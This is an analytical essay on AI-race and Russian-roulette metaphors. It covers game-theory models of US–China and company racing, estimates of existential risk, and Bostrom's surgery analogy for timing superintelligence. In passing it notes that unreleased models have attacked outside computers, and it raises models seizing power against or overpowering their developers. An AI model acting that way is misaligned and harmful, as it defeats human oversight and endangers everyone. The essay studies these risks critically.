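The arms race metaphor rests almost entirely on the assumption that rivals will keep going if one side slows down. People who use it may agree that AI is dangerous, but they think slowing down is more dangerous because somebody worse would build advanced AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version in a 2024 essay on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. "The free world's very survival will be at stake," he wrote. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes this passage as the essence of the view.

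### Three things called a race

A contest with a finish line, like the race to put a person on the Moon, ends when someone wins. An arms race between states has no finish line. Each side builds weapons because it sees the other building them, and this can go on until one runs out of money or a war starts. Companies competing for customers have no finish line either, but several can make money at once.

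An argument about AI can shift from one of these to another without anyone noticing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for business, but that doesn't mean that one of them will some day win for good, or that the United States and China are arming against each other. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that the leading companies are not building weapons, and treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of their success. The White House's 2025 AI plan invoked the space race, but Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no moment like astronauts planting a flag on the Moon.

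Written out as premises, the metaphor borrows from all three kinds of race:

1. A few identifiable rivals are competing.
2. They are all trying to reach the same goal.
3. Whoever reaches it first wins a lasting prize.
4. A rival's victory is more dangerous than the technology itself.
5. So each of them should go as fast as it can.

The arms race metaphor assumes that the rivals are in control, that none of them can stop the race alone, that the loser can't undo the result, and that the harm arrives on the day the wrong side wins. The investor Marc Andreessen stated the last assumption outright, in a line that Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes: "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

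### Two countries and a disaster

A simple game shows how much depends on that fourth premise. Countries A and B each choose to be careful or to race. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by being careful. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful doesn't help, because each country gains by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it.

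So far the technology is harmless. Now suppose that if anyone races, there is a probability p of a disaster that costs each country 20 in place of its usual payoff. A's payoffs become:

- both careful: 3
- A races alone: 4(1 − p) − 20p = 4 − 24p
- B races alone: 0(1 − p) − 20p = −20p
- both race: 1(1 − p) − 20p = 1 − 21p

Against a careful rival, racing is now better only if 4 − 24p is greater than 3, which means p must be below 1/24, or about 4%. Above that, the best response to a careful rival is to be careful too. The best response to a racing rival is still to race, since 1 − 21p is greater than −20p unless disaster is certain. Each country therefore races only if it fears that the other will. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone.

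How much trust does A need? If A thinks B will be careful with probability q, then being careful pays more when

q > (1 − p)/23p

The two countries need less trust in each other to hold back when the technology is more dangerous. If the chance of disaster is 5%, A has to be 83% sure that B will hold back to hold back too. If the chance is 10%, A has to be only 39% sure, and if it is 20%, 17% sure.

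*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, makes the general case. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster passes 10%. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to come second. This is meant to answer racing advocates such as Hunter Ash, whom the post quotes as saying "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

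The answer is correct but incomplete, because the fear of losing affects how much trust a country needs. Suppose coming second pays −10 instead of 0. The threshold in the example is still 1/24, but with a 10% chance of disaster, A has to be 88% sure that B will be careful, up from 39%. Ash's fear makes the careful outcome much harder to reach, though it doesn't turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

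Two other assumptions matter as much. The example gives both countries the same p, but real governments act on their own estimates. If B thinks the chance of disaster is only 1%, it expects 3.76 from racing against a careful rival and will race whatever A does. A can foresee this and will race too, even if it thinks the chance is 10%. The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If instead each racer brings its own independent risk p, a country facing a racing rival does better to be careful once p exceeds 1/21, and A should hold back whatever B does. The post's author accepts a version of this argument in a reply to a reader. The argument would apply if the loser's AI could cause the catastrophe as easily as the winner's.

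The same reader questioned whose payoffs these are, since a leader who hopes superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will cure ageing may think winning is worth a great deal of risk. The author thought this might describe the heads of AI companies better than government officials.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy institute RAND, presents a fuller version of the game. Two countries choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. If both think the advantage of being first exceeds the danger of hurrying, they are likely to hurry. If they think the danger is greater, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable. Because exactly one country is certain to build AGI in this game, it can't show whether the two could agree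 not to build it. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extended a similar RAND analysis to cumulative existential risks and found that these could create conditions for cooperation.

### Racing to the precipice

In the two-country game, the players are equally able and have only two options. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams, n. Each team has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

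A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, the teams are nearly equal, and a little recklessness is enough to win.

Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own. Take the case in which teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating an equally safe rival is worth se, so the cut gains it εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it had a 1/n chance of doing anyway, so it costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals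 the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/en

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/en, or zero if μ is at least en. It rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as skill matters more. The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
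|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Across the columns, more information generally increases the risk, which is surprising. A team that knows it is weak gambles, and a team that can see a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. But when skill and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Adding teams makes the race slightly safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the weak teams are the ones that gamble, and they seldom win a crowded race. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

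AI companies are probably closest to the right-hand column, since they sell their models and anyone can test them. This is compatible with the stag hunt because the two games concern different information. A country in a stag hunt needs to know whether its rival is being careful, while the damage in the other model comes from knowing how capable a rival is. An inspector could therefore help by reporting on a company's precautions without revealing how good its models are. Few inspectors could manage that, because a serious safety test measures what a model can do. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. Their advice to reduce enmity through joint projects and encourage teams to merge is easier to follow.

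### The case for winning

When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety in this model is Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A longer lead therefore lets the leader be more careful. This is also Aschenbrenner's best argument for racing. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," he wrote, because the United States could "cash in" part of it to make AI safe. He wanted Washington to use its position to negotiate an international safety regime. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could last indefinitely. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) call that fear reasonable but reject his conclusion.

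Amodei proposed something similar in 2024. Allied democracies would build AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they liberalised, and confront those that refused with superior military power. On this view, if somebody is going to have superintelligence, it matters a great deal who does, and a government that could be trusted with it has a duty to build it first.

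But the formula applies only to a team that already has a lead. The model assigns capabilities at random, so leads come from luck, and a team that wants to get further ahead has to cut its own safety. So the model can't support racing to gain a lead and then using it to slow down. That plan works only if the leader stays ahead, avoids a war on the way, and actually slows down when the time comes.

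Rendall and colleagues doubt all of this. The United States might not win. It would also have to reach superintelligence without China attacking first, then intimidate or disarm a nuclear-armed country without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly might help a dictator in the United States. They also see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence pursues the goals its makers intend. Companies have only a slightly better record, since the clearest case of a leading company slowing itself down is still Anthropic's 14-day wait.

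The danger of war is harder to judge. Rendall and his co-authors give reasons to think China and the United States would hesitate to attack each other's AI programmes. Both have nuclear weapons, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. That would give a rival less reason to strike first, but it would also make the prize smaller. If Fearon is wrong, the prize may be decisive, and the country about to lose has a strong reason to strike while it can. Advocates of racing assume the prize is big enough to justify the hurry, but a prize that big would also give rivals a motive to stop them from winning it.

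A Cold War example also counts against treating the rival as the main danger. The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of a bomb. An American method for keeping AI under control would likewise be worth sharing with China, whoever was ahead.

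### Does "arms race" fit?

Scholars have objected to the arms race label for different reasons. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that companies and states were changing their strategies, but warned that talk of a race might itself encourage people to cut corners on safety and might make conflict more likely. They looked for descriptions that would favour collaboration. In 2019, Heather Roff objected that the label misdescribes how countries are competing, since AI is not a weapon. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, developed her point in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He wrote that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than like a missile.

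Scharre applied the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more comparable rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast because each is responding to the other. Military spending normally grows by 4 or 5% a year, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10% and can reach 25%. The United States and China arguably met the other conditions but not the one on spending. The US military spent an estimated $5 billion on AI research in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget.

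More recent figures are less clear. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or roughly 31% a year. The 2020 estimate evidently counted more things as AI. That growth is faster than Wallace's threshold, but his threshold was for military spending as a whole, and AI is still a tiny part of that. In a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at around 1% of the American defence budget and spoke of an "adoption competition", in which the winner is whoever makes better use of technology both sides can get.

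His spending test has also become less informative because private companies now pay for most AI development. An army can acquire a powerful model without paying to develop it, so a military build-up based on commercial AI would barely show up in the defence budget.

Scharre still saw danger in military competition, but he preferred to call it a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. If one army automates its decisions to react faster, its rivals may feel forced to do the same, and all of them could end up with wars that people can't control. This can happen even when military spending is normal. The phrase "arms race" can add to the danger by persuading each side that it is behind. Haydn Belfield and a co-author made a related point in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic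 Scientists. They cited the history of nuclear competition, in which fear of the other side's progress could be overblown.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a later essay, "The Most Dangerous Fiction". Rendall and colleagues quote his view that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that some of these actors believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose, and that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Interested parties are sometimes right, though, so settling whether China is racing requires evidence about what China is doing.

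### What China says it wants

In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its more recent documents say little about AGI. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims to spread AI across many industries, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but that wording does not suggest a crash programme. The country's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

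Official documents may leave out secret programmes, so what the Chinese government does matters more. It has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state attempt at AGI. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They limit their conclusion to China's public statements and behaviour, and they point to an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

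The heads of some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, have said they want AGI, but these companies have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised around $2 billion from investors and its share offering, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt the American approach of training ever larger language models, and think a general intelligence would need a body that can act on the physical world.

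American officials don't agree on the finish line either. Under President Biden, many feared that the first country to reach AGI would dominate for good, and they restricted China's access to advanced chips. Under President Trump, the AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks defined winning as the world running on American technology. The government has since allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Those sales are sensible if the US is competing for market share, but they would be reckless in a race to superintelligence.

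So the premise that everyone is heading for the same goal looks weak for governments and stronger for companies, though it could become truer. A participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that Washington's new plan for winning the race made life very hard for Chinese people arguing for safety rules. In the stag hunt, such talk lowers q, and a country that was not racing may then have good reason to start.

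### How long a lead lasts

Which country is ahead depends on what one counts. CEPA complains that there are so many statistics, and so little agreement on which matter, that a careful selection can support any conclusion. Its own review points to an American lead, partly because US companies employ twice as many AI researchers. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* credits China with producing about half of the world's AI researchers, installing 54% of its industrial robots, dominating open-source AI models and building more new power capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. Both sets of figures can be right, since researchers trained in China may work elsewhere, and having more robots and power stations is a different kind of strength from having the best language model.

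For the best models, the most telling comparison is in reasoning, the technique of having a model work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had mastered the same approach, released R1. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1's existence alone helped DeepSeek, because it proved that the approach worked and showed competitors where to direct their efforts. The case shows that a Chinese company can quickly match an American breakthrough even when the American company tries to keep its methods secret, though one case from early 2025 can't show how far behind Chinese companies are at the end of 2026.

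Arbel and Tokson list other ways in which knowledge leaks. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Meta published models that DeepSeek built on, and reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. Developers can also train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If leaks like these are typical, a leader that speeds up also helps its rivals speed up.

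Some leads do last. The United States has kept its advantage in stealth aircraft for decades, and the makers of the most advanced chip-printing machines have kept theirs. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to factories and practical know-how, which nobody can copy from a paper. AI also depends on chips and power stations, so a leader might keep an advantage in computing long after its ideas have spread.

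Leaks also depend on what companies release. Distillation requires access to a model, so rivals can't distil the models that Anthropic and OpenAI have not released. They would have to steal them, though Arbel and Tokson say AI companies' defences are often too weak to stop a determined state. A company that withholds its best model for safety reasons may therefore also lengthen its lead.

The best argument for a lasting prize is that recursive self-improvement might give one developer a lead that nobody else could close. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, and they think competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began improving themselves. That may be true in the long run, but a competitor that stays four months behind can still fall further behind in capability. If the length of task AI can do doubles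 every four months, a four-month lead means the leader's models can do tasks twice as long. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would be four doublings, and the leader's models could do tasks 16 times as long.

Even then, a temporary lead would be decisive only if the leader used it before it ended. Arbel and Tokson say that the only ways to win permanently would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. Anyone who calls AI a race with a permanent prize should say which of these they mean.

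### Rivalry between companies

Competition among companies is much easier to see as a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who says the actual race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. There are few of them, several openly want AGI, and they watch one another closely. Arbel and Tokson say the companies change places on the leaderboards every month. According to Abraham and colleagues, Google co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks because he thought winning required it.

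Rivalry seems to have affected decisions about safety too. Anthropic once promised to pause alone, but now expects to pause if the other leading developers verifiably do. A player in a stag hunt would say the same, as would a player in a prisoner's dilemma who wanted to look cooperative. Others could distinguish the two only with a working system of verification.

But companies don't always behave as the metaphor predicts. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview despite having rivals. Developers also cut corners for reasons other than rivalry. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under time pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all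 the testing they could. AI companies also have investors and deadlines, and would still face that pressure without competition from China.

A government can make rules for all the companies competing in its country, but nobody can impose rules on both the United States and China. Scharre gives the example of automated share trading, which sometimes makes prices collapse within minutes. No trader would slow down alone, so regulators made exchanges halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. Congress could impose a similar rule on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without Beijing's consent and without changing which of them is ahead. But they would lose some of their lead over Chinese developers. If that lead is still about four months, a two-month delay for every American company would halve it.

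## Russian roulette: fixed odds and a single trigger

Rivalry may explain why companies and governments keep running a risk, but it doesn't tell anyone how big the risk is. People who want to convey its size often turn to Russian roulette, in which a player loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, holds the gun to their head and pulls the trigger. Applied to AI, the metaphor has these premises:

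1. Everyone knows the odds, which are one in six.
2. All the danger comes at one moment, when somebody pulls the trigger.
3. No skill or care can change the result.
4. A survivor wins nothing worth having.
5. The player chose to play.
6. So nobody should pull the trigger.

The case for refusing to play depends less on the odds than on whether survivors win anything worthwhile. If they win nothing, even one bullet in a thousand chambers is too many, and a player can refuse without knowing the exact odds. The odds matter when the prize is large. In a 2003 passage quoted in *WE'RE ALL PLAYING RUSSIAN ROULETTE* (Lofthouse, 2020), the astronomer Martin Rees called playing without a worthwhile prize "blazingly foolish", except for someone who placed very little value on their own life.

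### Other people's heads

The computer scientist Stuart Russell drops the assumption that the player chose to play. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called "a total dereliction of duty" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). In his version, companies hold the gun and everyone else is in front of it. Most people think they may take risks with their own lives that they may not take with a stranger's, so his criticism would hold even if the odds were much better than one in six.

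Russell doesn't think the people holding the gun are entirely free either. He blames governments because he believes that the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to disarm, but that rivals would overtake any who did so alone and investors would remove them.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, made a similar charge. In September 2026 he announced that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Gambling is a looser comparison than Russian roulette, because gamblers can win, and in some games skill improves their chances. Coxon's complaint was about whose lives the companies were staking, and it would hold even if the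 winner gained something.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. Hinton told the BBC that this estimate was "not unreasonable" (science writer Philip Ball, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*). A 10% risk is a little over half the risk of one pull in Russian roulette.

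### How many pulls?

A player who survives once may have to play again. If the player spins the cylinder before every pull, and each pull carries a risk p, the chance of dying at some point in n pulls is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each pull has a one in six chance of killing the player, the chance of death over six pulls is 1 − (5/6)^6, or about 0.67. A smaller risk also accumulates. At 1% a pull, 18 pulls are about as dangerous as one pull at one in six, and 69 pulls make death slightly more likely than not.

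The formula assumes that the pulls are independent. If the player spins only once, the bullet has to be in one of the six chambers, so death is certain by the sixth pull. The opposite case is a rack of guns in which one in six has a bullet in every chamber and the rest are empty. A player who picks a gun at random and survives the first pull can then keep pulling without any further danger. All three games are equally dangerous at the start:

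| Pulls | One gun in six fully loaded | One bullet, spun before every pull | One bullet, spun once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 17% | 42% | 50% |
| 6 | 17% | 67% | 100% |

AI could resemble any of these games. Developers might train all their models by one method that either keeps AI under control or doesn't, which would be like picking a gun from the rack. Each new model might instead have its own chance of going wrong. Or models might become more capable until one can overpower its developers. In that case, each safe pull brings the loaded chamber closer, so a record of safe pulls shouldn't reassure them.

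It is also unclear what counts as a pull of the trigger. It could be a training run, since unreleased models have already attacked outside computers and the danger therefore starts before a company sells anything. But nobody thinks that every training run so far could have killed everyone. A release is easier to date, but a company can often reverse it, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A developer can't reverse a release if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can keep a copy. The arrival of superintelligence fits the metaphor best, but it might happen only once, in which case risk would not accumulate over repeated pulls.

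The answer also affects what developers should do when a rival is about to fire. In the two-country game, joining a rival's race stopped making sense once a second racer added enough danger. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI that improves itself. It likens the case in which a second such process adds no damage to a common argument for going ahead, that the other side will do it anyway.

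### Removing the bullets

The philosopher Toby Ord did the most to link the odds of Russian roulette to humanity's future. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes in the next hundred years at one in six. His estimate for AI that doesn't share human values was lower, at one in ten. He gave one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

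Rees had given civilisation only an even chance of surviving the century. But as Ord told Lofthouse, Rees was counting collapses from which people might recover, while Ord counted only permanent ones. Estimates are also easy to confuse when they cover different periods. Hubinger's 10% was for one decade, and Ord's one in ten for AI was for a century. A 10% risk that recurred every decade would add up to about 65% over a century, but if the 10% is the risk of a single transition, the total stays near 10%.

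Ord's estimates already assume that people will respond to the danger. He wrote that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He suggested that humanity was perhaps heading for Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, but would remove one before it had to pull the trigger and might just have time to remove the other. Removing one bullet would cut the risk from one in three to one in six, and removing both would eliminate it.

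Unlike the odds in roulette, Ord's "one in six" already allows for people's efforts to reduce the risk. Safety research and regulation are attempts to take the bullet out of the cylinder, which a roulette player can't do. Including these efforts also makes the forecast hard to judge afterwards. If people read the figure and relax because Ord has already counted their efforts, the true risk will be higher than he said. If it alarms them and they do more than he expected, the risk will be lower.

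In February 2024, Ord wrote in *The Precipice Revisited* that none of the estimates had changed much and that the picture for AI was mixed. Companies were racing harder, but governments had begun to take the risk seriously. He also saw good news in language models, which had been trained on a vast amount of writing about human values and, unlike the game-playing systems he had worried about, were not inherently agents. Ord expected that people could turn them into agents, and developers have since done so, so part of this good news no longer holds.

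### Can anyone know the odds?

The odds in Russian roulette come from counting the revolver's chambers, and nobody can do that for AI. Ord asked readers to treat his figures as rough orders of magnitude that could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means a range of about 3% to 30%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA found even this surprisingly precise. He also couldn't tell whether the AI estimate covered only systems that seize power against their developers' wishes or also systems that faithfully obey a tyrant.

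One reader answered that it makes no sense to call such a belief accurate or inaccurate. A forecaster who gives many events a 10% chance is well calibrated if about one in ten of them happens. Extinction can't happen more than once, so one can only test the forecaster on other questions and hope the skill carries over.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a stronger conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late to be useful. But governments have to choose between speculative threats, and they put little effort into some of them, such as alien invasion. An estimate of 10% over a few decades would put AI among society's top priorities, so it matters a great deal whether anyone can justify that number.

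AI experts in one survey put the chance of human extinction within five years anywhere from one in 100 billion to one in ten, according to titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Larger surveys appear to show less disagreement, partly because people summarise them more crudely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites answers from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. The paper adopts 15% as its estimate of catastrophic risk. That may be a reasonable guess, but it doesn't follow from the survey, because the share of researchers who gave at least 10% is not an average of their estimates.

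There is also a statistical reason to expect the highest estimates to be too high. Anyone who estimates the size of a dozen threats will overestimate some and underestimate others, and the overestimates are more likely to end up at the top of the list. AI is at the top of Ord's list. This doesn't show that his figure is wrong, but if it is, it is more likely to be too high than too low.

Ball thinks the argument over numbers is a distraction. In his view, the AI industry has persuaded the public that only its own geniuses can understand what they are building, and journalists have barely asked what qualifies those people to predict extinction. That question is a good one, because training a language model doesn't give anyone practice at forecasting extinction. Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for the warnings, at least for Hinton, who left Google to speak more freely, and for Coxon,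 who said his warning was not a "marketing stunt".

But a decision often depends only on whether the risk is above or below a threshold. In the two-country game with a shared disaster, for example, racing against a careful rival was no longer worthwhile once the risk passed about 4%. Most of Ord's range for AI is above that threshold. Someone who believes the risk is one in 100 billion is far below it, and no survey can settle which estimate is right. A government that refuses to use any estimate still has to act as if the risk were large or small. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against policies that depend on a particular estimate, and weaker against precautions that would be worthwhile across most of the range.

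Where the threshold lies depends on what people stand to gain, which Russian roulette leaves out.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that "developing superintelligence is not like playing Russian roulette" and compares it instead to risky surgery. A patient with severe heart disease can expect to live several more months, with a small chance of dying each day. A bypass operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, it will add many years in better health. Bostrom argues that humanity's current condition is also fatal, since 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die. He replies to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

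Like Russian roulette, surgery is dangerous at one moment, and death is final. But refusing the operation isn't safe, surviving it is worth a great deal, and the patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. These differences let Bostrom calculate how much risk would be worth taking.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

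(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

So the average person could expect to live longer even if the launch had a 96% chance of killing everyone.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%, so Russian roulette, with its one-in-six risk of death, would still pass the test. A person with 40 years left breaks even on one pull of the trigger if survivors get 48 years, because 5/6 of 48 is 40. Hardly anyone would take that risk for eight extra years, so life expectancy must leave out something people care about.

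Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once, and his later models give extra years less value when a life is already long. He also tries discounting the future, usually by 3% a year. With that discount, a life with a yearly death rate m is worth 1/(m + 0.03) years. The 40 years become about 18 and the 1,400 become about 33, so the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, that limit would rise to 72%. Reasonable people could choose any of these assumptions, and the choice moves the threshold by dozens of percentage points.

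### When to operate

A patient can also postpone surgery. In Bostrom's next model, safety research steadily reduces the risk of a launch while people go on dying of other causes. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. Without discounting, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to

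(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, this level is 32%, or nearly two bullets in a six-chamber revolver. A world that started with the odds of Russian roulette would already be below it and should launch at once. If research removed 20% a year, the level would be about 10%, and the same world should wait roughly two years and five months. Faster research reduces the risk more for each year of waiting, but very fast research soon reduces it enough that further waiting is unnecessary.

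One of Bostrom's simplifications exaggerates the harm of waiting. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant death rate, he has to set the rate at 2.5% a year. But 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, since most people now alive are far from old age. A short delay would therefore lose less than a third as many lives as the model implies. With the real death rate and 5% yearly progress, the formula favors launching once the risk is down to about 12% instead of 32%, so a world facing a one-in-six risk should wait. The 12% threshold would rise as people now alive grew older.

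Other treatments could also make the operation less urgent. Bostrom says that if people became confident that medicine would soon cut age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. In his more elaborate models, he assumes that safety research will go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to study. The best course in these models is often to reach that point quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

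### The patients

Surgeons ask for consent, and Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom doesn't mention it, although this operation would be on everybody at once. He concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority. He also expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is his guess, not a survey result, but Bostrom's model doesn't account for such a preference.

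Bostrom has replied to readers that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks and benefits can inform that decision whoever ought to make it. This is a fair defence of doing the analysis, but it doesn't address Russell's complaint, because a few companies could still begin the operation without asking anyone.

The patients' interests also differ. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, and that giving priority to the worst off is a reason to hurry. He assumes that superintelligence would bring people's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a 20-year-old would therefore gain little from a launch this year rather than next, and waiting could make it much safer, but an 80-year-old may not live long enough to wait.

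According to a footnote in the paper, the probability of doom could more generally stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The simple model then gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies and a certainty that 97% of people die while the rest live for 1,400 years. One critic argued that almost everybody would find the second option monstrous, and that the first is worse for anyone who cares whether humanity continues, since it will probably leave no survivors.

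Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis would be highly misleading. The paper encourages that misreading by labelling its table of thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk". He also said that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected numbers are the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Those are good reasons to reject the second deal, but they also show that a calculation of average lifespans leaves out a lot.

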